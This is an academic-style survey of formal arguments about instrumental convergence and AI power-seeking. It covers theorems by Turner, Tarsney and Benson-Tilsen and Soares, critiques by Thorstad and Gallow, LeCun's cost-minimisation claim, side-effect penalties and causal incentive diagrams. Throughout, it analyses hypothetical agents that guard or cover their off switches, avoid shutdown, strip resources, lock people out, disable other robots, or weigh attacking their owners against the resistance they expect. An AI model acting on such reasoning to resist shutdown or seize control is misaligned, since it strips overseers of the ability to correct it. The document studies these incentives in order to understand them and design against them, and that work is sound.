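The robot at the junction falls under the third row because it can't enter a room and also be off, so its sets are comparable only after relabelling. Tarsney shows why this supports no more than weak convergence. In his counterexample, the first path leads to a single fixed lottery, and the second leads to a choice between two lotteries that differ in how far they favour outcome 2 over outcome 1. Agents that prefer outcome 1 take the first path and agents that prefer outcome 2 take the second, so they split evenly. The additional lottery is useful only to agents that would have taken the second path without it.

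A bounded goal can satisfy the most demanding condition and still give an agent very little reason to seek control. Suppose a robot can deliver the coffee with any probability up to 0.99, and better equipment would raise that maximum to 0.990001. Every agent of this kind prefers to have the equipment. Tarsney points out that an agent may accept some risk of a worse outcome to get such an advantage, but here a risk of about one in a million of ruining the delivery would deter it. His results include no estimate of the size of the gain, and he adds that the odds most worth knowing are those for an agent that would probably fail and would face severe consequences for failing.

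The set of lotteries also explains why he finds near-absolute power the most predictive case. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent can do better than to have it. Because expected utility changes smoothly with the set of lotteries, nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Lesser kinds of power can't always be ranked, so they are less predictive.

An agent with a bounded task faces a choice like the coffee robot's choice about its off switch. If a failed attempt ruins the task, trying to seize near-absolute power is worthwhile only when the probability $q$ of getting it exceeds the probability $p$ of succeeding by ordinary means. A coffee robot with $p=0.99$ would need better than a 99 per cent chance of taking over the world. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of copying a strawberry by ordinary means would need a chance of takeover only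 slightly better than one in a thousand. Tarsney expects most agents to find such power attractive unless their prospects are already very good, as the coffee robot's are, or seeking it has very serious downsides.

Power in this sense also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. In Tarsney's example, several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses anything. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer.

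### Resources from places the agent does not care about

A robot that cares about one cup is indifferent to almost everything else, and might seem likely to leave it alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, studied this idea with a universe made of separate regions. The agent acts in every region, may use resources from one region in another, and adds up the utilities of the regions' final states. They proved three theorems about a region from which the agent can take resources without a lasting cost:

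1. If the agent is indifferent to the region and such a plan is compatible with an optimal strategy, some optimal strategy does something there that yields new resources.
2. If those resources also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal strategy does so.
3. This remains true if the agent cares about the region, provided that the improvement elsewhere is greater than the difference between the region's best and worst states.

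"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates its theorems with a universe of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose a workshop contains three 0s, a village contains three bits of any kind, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the workshop. It burns all three bits in the village to get enough energy to change all three 0s. If the agent instead has the bounded goal of at least one 1 in the workshop, it needs to burn only one bit, from either the village or the workshop, and gains nothing by burning more.

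The difference comes from the condition in theorem 2, which fails once the agent can reach its target with what it has, because no further resource leads to a better result. Theorem 1 still applies, but it implies only that taking more resources can be as good as leaving them, so even the smallest penalty for taking them would make leaving them better. The agent's indifference to the village protects the village only while the agent has enough to reach its target.

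Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that Earth would be worth stripping even for an agent with access to the rest of the solar system, because each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and plants and other living matter hold about a hundred million more. Heating a cup of water takes less than a hundred thousand joules, so a day's sunlight on one square metre could heat over a hundred cups. The argument is therefore much stronger for an agent that can always use more energy than for one that makes coffee.

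But their model has no uncertainty, and uncertainty can bring the incentive back. If the robot is 99 per cent sure of success, further resources could still be worth up to 0.01 to it. By the logic of theorem 3, designers can counter this by making the robot value the village at more than 0.01, as long as stripping the village would lower the robot's score on its own objective by at least that much.

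Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds little that is new in the theorems about indifference. He argues that we don't need a theorem to predict that someone who doesn't care about the welfare of coffee beans will grind them up. He adds that the designers of a machine in the bit universe choose how much weight it gives to the human region. If they make that weight large, the same theorems imply that resources will go to people.

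This is a fair criticism of any argument that simply assumes a low weight. But an agent can care about a region and still change it. An agent that gives weight to the 1s in the village will change as many of its bits to 1 as it can and burn the rest, even if the villagers liked their 0s. The weight protects people only if it is placed on what they value. Bounded tasks make this easier, because the designers can ask for the village to stay as it was instead of describing an ideal one.

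### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow uses a similar method but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Because we know nothing about what she wants, he assigns a random value to each way the world could turn out, which he calls a world. Each world's value has the same expected value, is equally likely to fall above or below it, and gives no information about the value of any other world.

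In a single decision, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer option $A$ to option $B$ as the reverse, even if $A$ is "acquire a steel mill" and $B$ is "do nothing". With more than two options a bias appears. Let $P_A(W)$ be the probability of world $W$ if Sia chooses $A$. Gallow measures how little an option leaves to chance by

$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

which is 1 if the result is certain and 0.5 if there are four equally likely results. If Sia's values for the worlds follow a normal distribution, the probability that $A$ is her best option rises with this number. (So does the probability that it is her worst.)

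If the robot with four end states can be certain of the result of every plan, each plan is best with a probability of 25 per cent, so the robot avoids shutting down with a probability of 75 per cent, as in the count by Turner and colleagues. If the result of shutting down is certain but each room could lead to any of four equally likely worlds, the probability that shutting down is best rises to about 35 per cent. It never exceeds 50 per cent, however unpredictable the rooms become.

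Gallow does find a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. In an online discussion of a draft, he explained that an early action followed by more choices belongs to more of the available plans, which favours it, but that those plans tend to have less predictable results, which counts against it. He did not know which effect would be stronger in the case he was discussing. He also doubts that either bias favours survival as such. If Sia is disruptive, keeping her in operation may leave more to chance than ending her life.

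But his random desires are a poor model of bounded goals. If we learn that Sia likes one world because her coffee is on the desk, we learn something about every other world with coffee on the desk. Such an objective sorts an enormous number of worlds into two groups, and drawing a separate value for each world would almost never produce that pattern. Reassigning rewards among states has a similar problem. It keeps the number of good states the same but scatters them, so most of the rearranged versions of "one coffee" aren't about coffee.

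When Gallow considers a specific bounded goal, he reasons from the goal itself. He argues that if Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, she has no need to improve her mind, develop technology or hoard resources, and doing so would only delay the milk. His argument holds when such preparation takes more time than it saves, as it would on most trips to the shop.

### Dreamland

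The counts also depend on how the theorist divides the world into states. Thorstad shows this by replacing the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network.

Suppose Dreamland has ten states and the robot can still choose the kitchen, the office or the garden instead. If exactly one of the thirteen end states is good, entering Dreamland is better in ten assignments and going on is better in three. With a single shutdown state, the count was three to one in favour of going on. The majority has reversed, even though a robot in Dreamland affects the outside world no more than one that is off.

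Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy safeguard in offering it to every machine they build. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the dream states are much alike and value them alike, then the number of states doesn't determine what agents do, and the argument that they will avoid shutdown also loses its support.

Thorstad's example is persuasive partly because the agent can't visit Dreamland after it has entered a room. If it could, going on would keep all thirteen end states available, and the only advantage of entering Dreamland at once would be saving time. Real machines can usually keep their options open in this way, since a working robot can often switch itself off later but can't then switch itself back on. This reply preserves a reason to stay in operation without counting states, and it corresponds to Tarsney's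 result for an option that includes everything the other one offers. It doesn't help when the agent has only one chance to enter Dreamland.

The other reply is to accept that agents would treat the dream states alike, and to explain why. The coffee robot's objective gives every dream state zero utility because none of them contributes a coffee, so adding a thousand more would not change its choice. Splitting one state into many equally good ones changes the count over possible objectives, but not what an agent with a fixed objective does. A theorist who relies on the count therefore has to explain why the agent might care about the differences between the states. Most tasks that people give to machines concern the world outside the machine, which is a good reason to count different deliveries separately and different dreams together.

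Thorstad is right that this abandons neutrality about goals, because it adds a premise about which goals machines are likely to have. The premise is plausible, but if we allow it, we also have to allow what we know about bounded tasks. If a robot's only goal is to put one coffee on a desk by ten o'clock, the only difference that matters to that goal is whether the coffee gets there on time. Once the robot has succeeded, staying on and being switched off are equally good by that goal, however many things the robot could do if it stayed on.

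### From possible goals to actual ones

If an agent values being shut down at 3 and no other state above 2, it will shut itself down. Most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown, by Turner and colleagues' count. Thorstad objects that the agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He compares it with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but neither fact makes him likely to rob her.

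The count is more useful to an observer who doesn't know what the agent values. Thorstad replies that this reading assumes designers could easily have produced the rearranged values. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They say that without other information we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power when their theorems' conditions hold, but that we also know designers try to specify good rewards. They add that it may be hard to find rewards that avoid the problem, and they don't claim to have proved that superintelligent machines will seek power.

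Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume an agent that is highly competent but learns from rewards in a crude way. He calls this the wise fool problem. The objection applies less to Tarsney's version, which doesn't assume that the agent learns from rewards.

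## Minimising compared with maximising

Most work on instrumental convergence assumes an agent that maximises something. Yann LeCun objected to this assumption in a joke on Twitter, in which "doomers" warn that a machine designed to maximise utility will inevitably diverge. Engineers reply that they only design machines that minimise costs, and that because a cost has a lower bound at zero, minimising it can't cause divergence "unless you're really stupid".

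The number of paperclips a machine has can diverge, meaning grow without limit, but a parcel that is zero minutes late can't be any less late. If LeCun is right, engineers can give a machine a natural stopping point just by writing its goal as a cost to minimise.

### LeCun's argument at its strongest

LeCun (2023) proposes a machine that uses a world model to predict where each sequence of actions would lead, and chooses the sequence with the lowest total cost. Part of the cost measures how far the predicted state is from the goal. The rest consists of guardrails, which are terms that penalize unsafe behaviour and that the machine can't change. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe "by design", unlike large language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning.

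Suppose a coffee robot of this kind has a cost of 1 if the coffee doesn't arrive and a guardrail cost of 5 for tampering with its off switch. If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, leaving the switch alone has an expected cost of 0.01 and disabling it has a cost of 5, so the robot leaves it alone. Once it has delivered the coffee, its cost is close to zero, and if using energy to move also counts as a cost, it does best to stand still. This design deals with both faults of the enchanted broom, because the goal has an end and the objective includes something besides the goal.

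A floor on the cost doesn't limit how much a machine will do to lower it. Suppose a machine has made $x$ paperclips and its cost is $1/(1+x)$. Ten paperclips bring the cost down to about 0.091, and ten thousand bring it down to about 0.0001. The cost approaches zero but never reaches it, so the machine always has a reason to make another paperclip.

In practice, people often minimise quantities that can't reach their lower bound. In the first stage of training a language model, for example, developers minimise a loss that would be zero only if the model predicted every next word with certainty. No model can do that, because people don't write predictably enough. Developers have used more and more computing power to lower this loss, and they stop when the budget runs out.

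Even when an agent can reach zero cost, it may keep acting because residual doubt keeps the expected cost above zero. In the coffee example, the guardrail protects the off switch, and a designer could give a maximiser the same guardrail by subtracting 5 from its reward. The guardrail also has to penalise the right thing. Counting every injury in the building gives the robot a reason to lock people out of the stairwell, while counting only the injuries it causes does not.

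### Changing the sign

For any cost $C$, an action has the lowest expected cost exactly when it has the highest expected value of $-C$:

$$\arg\min_a\,\mathbb{E}[C\mid a]=\arg\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[-C\mid a]$$

If a cost $C$ is never below 0, then the utility $-C$ is never above 0, so a lower bound on cost is an upper bound on utility. The forum post *lecun says making a utility function is intractable* quotes a passage in which LeCun accepts this equivalence, describing a cost as "a negative reward".

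Adding 1 to every utility doesn't affect an agent's choices, so the machine that minimises $1/(1+x)$ behaves exactly like one that maximises

$$1-\frac{1}{1+x}=\frac{x}{1+x}.$$

The cost-minimiser has the same bounded utility that led a machine to make 10,000 paperclips even though it could have made ten, so if that machine is dangerous, the cost-minimiser is too.

Minimising a cost is equivalent to maximising its negative, but not to maximising the cost itself. A machine that minimises the number of paperclips has the opposite goal to one that maximises it. People also tend to use "minimise" for things that can't fall below zero, such as delays, errors and waste, and "maximise" for things with no obvious upper limit, such as profit. LeCun's advice is reasonable if it means that engineers should prefer goals with a minimum of zero. Those goals are safer when zero is easy to reach, and restating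 them as maximising the negative wouldn't change that.

### Counting the goals of a minimiser

The theorems that count possible goals also survive a change of sign. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified game of Pac-Man that has three possible endings. The player can die to a ghost by going one way, or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple by going the other. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings:

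| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | A maximiser chooses | A minimiser chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | Cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Ghost |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Ghost |

The maximiser and the minimiser each stay alive in four of the six cases. They die in different cases, but the totals match because each ending has the highest value as often as it has the lowest. More generally, minimising 10, 5 and 0 is the same as maximising −10, −5 and 0, and the theorem already covers every arrangement of those numbers.

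Turner and Tadepalli also proved that the tendency grows with the number of options. If one direction offers 500 copies of what the other offers, it is the better choice for at least 500 times as many of the rearranged goals. They showed that this holds for minimisers too.

These results require the decision rule to be *retargetable*, which means that whenever the agent chooses death, some swap of the values would make it choose to live. A rule that always chooses the ghost fails this condition. However, a rule that ignores the values and picks an ending at random also survives two times out of three. The count can therefore favour survival even when the agent isn't trying to survive, so it is a poor guide to how hard an agent with a known cost function would work to stay alive.

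### Reaching zero, holding it and being switched off

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a laundry robot that earns its reward by cleaning dirty clothes. It might deliberately soil clean clothes so that it can wash them again. A robot whose cost is the number of dirty garments has no such incentive, because its objective measures dirty clothes instead of washes. Using a cost instead of a reward makes no difference here, since a robot that lost a point of reward for every dirty garment would behave in the same way.

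Several costs could be appropriate for a laundry robot, and they all have a floor at zero:

| Cost | Can the robot reach zero? | Does it have to keep the cost at zero? | What if someone switches it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty garments at 6pm today | Yes, if it has time | No | Unwashed garments still count |
| Hours that garments spend dirty, added up from now on | Only if people stop dirtying clothes | Yes | The total keeps rising |
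| Garments that the robot damages | Yes, by doing nothing | Yes, but doing nothing is enough | It can't damage anything |

A robot that minimises the dirty clothes left at 6pm washes them and stops. A robot that minimises the total hours clothes spend dirty has a continuing reason to control what the family wears, even though its goal sounds modest. If the family dirties four garments a day and each waits six hours for a wash, the total rises by 24 hours every day. This robot could reduce that increase to zero by locking the wardrobe. The robot that minimises damage is safe around the wardrobe, but it won't do any laundry unless its objective also includes that.

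The final column of the table matters because some systems treat shutdown as a reward of zero from then on. Suppose a robot has a cost of 0.2 per hour during a ten-hour shift. Staying on costs 2 and being off costs 0, so it prefers to be off. Suppose an engineer then subtracts each hourly cost from 1 to get a positive reward, but leaves the reward for being off at zero. The robot earns 8 by staying on and nothing by being off, so it has reason to protect itself from shutdown. If the engineer also gave the off state a reward of 1 per hour, being off would earn 10, and the robot would again prefer to be off.

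Martin and colleagues proved that their idealised agent can switch from seeking shutdown to avoiding it. The switch comes from changing every value except the one for shutdown, though an engineer who thinks only about minimising and maximising could easily attribute it to the sign.

### Avoiding one outcome or seeking one

People often minimise things they want to avoid, such as fires, and maximise things they want to bring about. This suggests another way minimising and maximising agents might differ. Tarsney makes the difference precise in Proposition 5.

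Suppose there are $n$ possible outcomes and an agent can acquire one of two kinds of control:

- A veto lets it rule out one outcome of its choice. The others are then equally likely, with a probability of $1/(n-1)$ each.
- A boost lets it make one outcome of its choice more likely. That outcome then has a probability of $3/(n+2)$, and each of the others has a probability of $1/(n+2)$.

An *avoider* has a utility of 0 for one bad outcome and 1 for all the others. A *seeker* has a utility of 1 for one good outcome and 0 for all the others. With ten outcomes, their expected utilities are:

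| Agent | With the veto | With the boost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoider | 1 | 11/12 ≈ 0.917 | Veto |
| Seeker | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 | 3/12 = 0.25 | Boost |

The avoider can use the veto to rule out the bad outcome. With the boost, it can only make some good outcome more likely, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of the bad one. The seeker gains little from the veto, because ruling out one unwanted outcome leaves eight more. The avoider would give up as much as 0.083 of utility to have the veto instead of the boost, and the seeker would give up as much as 0.139 to have the boost instead.

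Tarsney concludes that no ranking of situations by power can reliably predict, for every pair, which one agents with unknown goals will choose. A random process for assigning goals could treat all ten outcomes alike and still produce almost only avoiders, whom he calls "easy to please", or almost only seekers, whom he calls "hard to please". A ranking that puts the veto above the boost would fail for the seekers, and the reverse ranking would fail for the avoiders.

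We can write either goal as a loss to minimise. If the bad outcome counts as a loss of 1, the avoider's expected loss is 0 with the veto and 1/12 with the boost. If missing the good outcome counts as a loss of 1, the seeker's expected loss is 8/9 with the veto and 3/4 with the boost. Both agents are now minimising, but the avoider still prefers the veto and the seeker still prefers the boost. A robot that minimises its distance from one hard-to-reach place is a seeker, even though its goal is phrased as minimising.

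An agent trying to prevent an outcome has reason to acquire locks, alarms and the authority to stop people, whereas an agent trying to bring one about has more use for tools and materials. The first agent isn't necessarily safer. A smoke alarm and a fire extinguisher might be enough to prevent a fire in one kitchen, but preventing anyone, anywhere, from ever making another paperclip would require control over a great many people.

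### An agent that minimises its side effects

One proposal for making agents safer is to penalize them for changing anything unnecessarily. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a machine that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalize that specifically. A general penalty for side effects would cover such cases, but it could lead the machine to keep its surroundings exactly as they are.

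Whether it does so depends on the *baseline*, the state of the world with which the designer compares the result. Suppose a robot is sorting parcels in a workshop and a colleague is about to move ten boxes to another shelf. The robot pays 1 for each box that differs from the baseline:

| Baseline | Cost of letting her move the boxes | Cost of stopping her |
|---|---|---|
| The workshop as it was when the robot started | 10 | 0 |
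| The workshop as it would have been if the robot had done nothing | 0 | 10 |

A robot that minimises change from the starting state has reason to stop a colleague from changing things. If its baseline is instead what would have happened had it done nothing, it has reason to leave her alone. The robot is minimising in both cases, so the incentive to control the colleague comes from the baseline.

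Using inaction as the baseline also causes problems. It can give an agent reason to undo the good effects of its task, as when Yudkowsky's imagined machine cures cancer and then makes sure the patients die anyway. Designers can avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, instead of with never having acted. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) uses such a baseline, but acknowledges that it doesn't penalise the agent for harm that doing nothing would also have caused. For example, a self-driving car that did nothing on a bend would crash, so the penalty wouldn't count a crash caused by bad steering. The paper suggests using "following the road" as the baseline instead, though it is hard to define a suitable default for every task.

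Turner's alternative way of measuring side effects, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could do a range of other tasks. Suppose a robot has a 0.6 probability of completing one of these tasks, and a master key would raise this to 0.9. Taking the key would incur a penalty of 0.3, as would losing a tool if that lowered the probability to 0.3. Because gaining control is itself penalised, an agent minimising the penalty has a reason to avoid gaining control.

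Turner tested the method in small grid worlds and in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agents behaved cautiously and still did their tasks. In the grid worlds, the method worked even when the other tasks were randomly generated, so designers don't have to know in advance what the agent might damage. He doesn't claim to have found a reliable way to stop AI systems from seeking power, and a penalty that works in a grid world could miss important effects in a real workshop.

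### An agent that minimises surprise

In information theory, the surprise of an observation $s$ is

$$-\log_2 p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that the agent's model gave it. An observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of about 10 bits. According to the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things act to keep their long-run surprise low.

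Critics argue that a creature that minimises surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, argues that because dark rooms have limited appeal, perception and action must have purposes beyond reducing surprise. If the critics are right about what the objective implies, an agent that minimises surprise would leave the rest of the world alone.

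Defenders of the theory answer that surprise depends on what the agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* points out that most agents would find being shut in a dark room highly surprising. Suppose a woman's model gives a probability of 0.001 to spending a day in the dark and divides the rest equally among 16 kinds of ordinary day. The dark day has a surprise of about 10 bits and each ordinary day about 4, so she avoids the room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect long periods in the dark.

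This reply answers the objection for agents whose expectations are fixed. If the woman's model adjusted quickly to her experience, a few weeks in the room would make the darkness unsurprising. The reply also implies that an agent's expectations explain most of its behaviour. Minimising surprise could lead someone who expects to rule a country to seize power, and someone who expects a quiet life to stay at home.

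In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents whose model does adjust, giving them more reward for states that resemble those already seen in the current episode. In a static environment, such an agent may keep surprise low by doing very little, but the researchers chose environments that become disordered unless the agent acts. In Tetris, blocks pile up until the player clears them. The agent learned to play almost perfectly without reward for clearing rows, because a tidy board is more predictable. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff.

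The agent can also accept more surprise now to have less later. In one maze, enemies pursued the agent, and doors that changed position led to a safe room. With an added bonus for exploring, the agent learned to search for the doors, even though searching was more surprising than staying put. A minimiser can therefore put considerable effort into reaching a stable position, especially if its surroundings would otherwise keep changing.

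Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, put the dark room itself into an experiment. Their environment has an empty room and a busy room with moving particles, and the agent sees only a small area around itself. It can stop a particle permanently by tagging it. To see why the definition of surprise matters here, suppose there is one particle. At each step it moves to one of four neighbouring cells with equal probability, and over time it spends equal time in each of 64 cells. Once the agent has settled into a plan, the costs in bits are:

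| What the cost measures | Hide in the empty room | Follow the particle | Stop the particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise at what the agent sees next | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Uncertainty about where the particle is now | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread of the particle's positions over time | 6 | 6 | 0 |

An agent that cares only about what it sees can hide in an empty room, which takes less effort than finding and stopping a moving particle. An agent that wants to know where the particle is has to leave the room, but then it only needs to watch. An agent that minimises how much the particle's position varies has to stop the particle.

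The trained agents behaved in much the same way. An agent trained with Berseth and colleagues' method, applied to what it could see, often hid in the empty room. An agent rewarded for gaining information about the hidden state of the world found the particles and watched them without stopping them. When Rhinehart and colleagues rewarded an agent for keeping its beliefs about the world certain and stable, it sought out the particles and stopped them. A similar agent in Doom reliably shot approaching monsters, although it received no reward for killing them.

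Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with this objective might learn to trap or disable one another, because other robots are hard to predict. Such a robot might also trap or destroy nearby living things unless it expected cooperation to make the future more predictable. The experiments used small simulated worlds, but the agents differed mainly in what their objectives measured. The incentive for control came from the objective of reducing changes in the world, including changes the agent could not see.

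### An agent that minimises suffering

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1940s that public policy should aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. In 1958, R. N. Smart replied in the journal *Mind* with an objection to negative utilitarianism, the general view that reducing suffering is all that matters. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. People would certainly suffer if they went on living, so a ruler who only wanted to minimise suffering would have a duty to use the weapon.

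Suppose 8 billion people have an average of 50 years left to live, and each year of life contains one unit of suffering. If everyone is left alive, total suffering is 400 billion units, even without counting later generations. Using the weapon reduces it to zero. This minimum can be reached only because an empty world contains no suffering, so LeCun's stopping point is in this case the end of humanity.

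A ruler who doesn't yet have the weapon would have reason to seek it, though the attempt could be too risky. If a failed attempt would start a war that added 40 billion units of suffering, trying reduces expected suffering only if the chance of success is greater than $1-400/440$, or about 9 per cent. Once everyone is dead, the ruler's goal requires no further control, unless suffering could arise again.

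Maximising the negative of suffering gives the same answer as minimising suffering, but changing what the objective counts can give a different one. If each lost year of life also adds two units to the total being minimised, using the weapon adds 800 billion units, and the ruler has reason to leave people alive. A ruler who maximises happiness minus suffering would also spare them if their lives contain more happiness than suffering, but might prefer to replace them with beings who would be happier still. The incentive to destroy the world therefore comes from an objective that leaves out everything good about being alive.

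The objective could instead count only the suffering that the ruler causes. Doing nothing and painless destruction would then both score zero, so even a small penalty for killing would rule out the weapon. But a ruler with this objective would have no reason to relieve pain it did not cause.

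## What the agent must believe about the world

An agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its objective. For example, a ruler who wanted to minimise suffering would use a painless weapon only if they knew it existed and believed it would work. An agent's beliefs form its *world model*, which represents how the world works and what the agent's own actions would cause. Researchers apply the term to many kinds of system. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions video generators and learned simulators, among others, and notes that different models may represent different parts of the world. An agent's world model can therefore be excellent and still omit the agent's own off switch.

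A chess program has no reason to stop someone from unplugging its computer, even though that would end the game. Programmers supply the rules, so the program can work out the position after any sequence of moves, but its world model doesn't include the computer it runs on. Omohundro's chess robot also has the goal of winning at chess, but it fights its operator. The difference is that its world model includes the operator.

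### Four beliefs

Suppose a robot has to bring one coffee and could first put a cover over its off switch. The cover looks worthwhile only if the robot's world model contains four things:

- The robot itself, as something that can be stopped. Let $s$ be the probability that pressing the switch stops it.
- A threat. Let $t$ be the probability that someone tries to press the switch.
- An action that affects the threat. Let $a$ be the share of attempts that the cover would prevent.
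- A link to the objective. Let $\ell$ be the amount by which stopping the robot lowers the chance that the coffee arrives.

The cover then raises the chance of coffee by

$$s\times t\times a\times \ell.$$

Suppose the switch always works, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone tries to press it, and the cover would prevent 80 per cent of attempts. The coffee arrives with probability 0.95 if the robot keeps running and 0.05 if it stops, since a colleague might bring it instead. The gain is $1\times0.05\times0.8\times0.9=0.036$. Changing any one of the four beliefs can remove it:

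| What the robot believes instead | Number that changes | Gain from the cover |
|---|---|---|
| The switch isn't connected to anything | $s=0$ | 0 |
| Nobody will try to press it | $t=0$ | 0 |
| Anyone who wants to press it will lift the cover | $a=0$ | 0 |
| If the robot stops, a colleague is just as likely to deliver | $\ell=0$ | 0 |

Weakening the beliefs also shrinks the gain sharply, because the four numbers are multiplied together. If the robot halved all four, the gain would fall to a sixteenth of its original size, about 0.002.

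These beliefs don't have to be true. A robot may guard an off switch that no longer works, or ignore one that does. Keeping a robot ignorant of its switch is also a fragile safeguard, since it could learn about the switch from one overheard remark. The robot doesn't need much of a concept of itself either. If it has learned only that pressing the red button prevents coffee from arriving, it has a reason to keep people away from the button.

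### Drawing the beliefs as a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed a way to check for such reasons without knowing the probabilities. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which show an agent's decision, the relevant facts about the world and the agent's utility. An arrow from one item to another means that it directly affects it. For the coffee robot, the diagram could be:

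$$
\begin{array}{ccccccc}
\text{Cover the switch?} & \to & \text{Switch pressed} & \to & \text{Robot running} & \to & \text{Coffee arrives}\\
 & & \uparrow & & & & \\
 & & \text{Owner's plans} & & & &
\end{array}
$$

The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if its influence on $X$ alone could make a difference to its expected utility. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is a decision $d$ such that

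$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}]\neq\mathbb{E}[U],$$

where $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ behaved as it would under decision $d$ while the agent's decision had its usual effect on everything else. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 5 for covering the switch, so the robot leaves it alone and has an expected utility of 0.905. If the switch behaved as though it had a cover, but the robot paid no penalty, the figure would be 0.941. The two differ, so the robot has a control incentive on the switch even though it doesn't act on it. An incentive in this sense is a reason, which other reasons can outweigh.

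Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive on $X$ exactly when arrows lead from the decision to $X$ and on to the utility. "Switch pressed" and "robot running" pass this test, but "owner's plans" fails because no arrows lead there from the decision. The robot would benefit from setting the owner's plans, but it can't. If the designers let it talk to the owner, they add an arrow, and the robot may then have reason to influence those plans. A variable can also fail because it doesn't affect the utility. If the cover also keeps dust off the switch, the robot causes that change but has no incentive to, so the test doesn't detect such side effects.

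Three of the four beliefs correspond to arrows in the diagram, and deleting any of those arrows removes the incentive whatever the probabilities are. The fourth belief, that there is a threat, has no arrow. If the robot is sure that nobody will press the switch, it gains nothing by covering it, yet the diagram is unchanged and still passes the test. A path shows only that some probabilities would produce an incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives and that its user has to know what causes what. Their proofs also cover only a single decision, although choosing a whole policy can count as one.

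The test is most useful for redesigning an objective. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. Posts affect a user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system may have reason to make users more emotional if that makes their clicks easier to predict. The researchers suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions doesn't increase its reward. This works only if the separate model accurately describes the original user and doesn't reflect the effects of earlier posts.

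A designer could do the same for the coffee robot by scoring its plans with a separate model that assumes nobody touches the switch. The robot would then gain nothing by covering the switch, but it would also have no reason to keep the switch working. Soares's correction for the broom had the same flaw.

### How much resistance the agent expects

Zador's warning to Russell about retaliation concerned what the robot believes about other people. He added that people might build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robot. He argued that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have many other ways to protect itself, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He concluded that killing people would hardly ever be the best plan. Russell answered that we are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

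Both points can be correct. Suppose the robot succeeds with probability 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone, 0.99 if it shields the switch and nobody interferes, and 1 if it attacks its owner and nobody interferes. If people do interfere, it fails. Its best plan depends on how likely it thinks that is:

| Chance that people stop it if it shields the switch | Chance that they stop it if it attacks | Success if it does neither | Success if it shields | Success if it attacks |
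|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 80% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A weak robot among watchful people leaves its off switch alone. A robot that expects people to resist violence but overlook a shield chooses the shield. This supports Zador's claim that the robot won't attack, but also Russell's claim that it still takes control. A robot attacks only if it expects no effective resistance. A perfect force field would serve such a robot equally well, but its objective gives it no reason to prefer the force field, so Zador's argument is less reassuring about very powerful agents.

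To deter the robot, retaliation also has to come before the errand is done. If people need an hour to organise a response and the errand takes ten minutes, a robot that cares only about this coffee loses nothing when they arrive. A short horizon therefore weakens deterrence, but it also means the robot needs control for only ten minutes.

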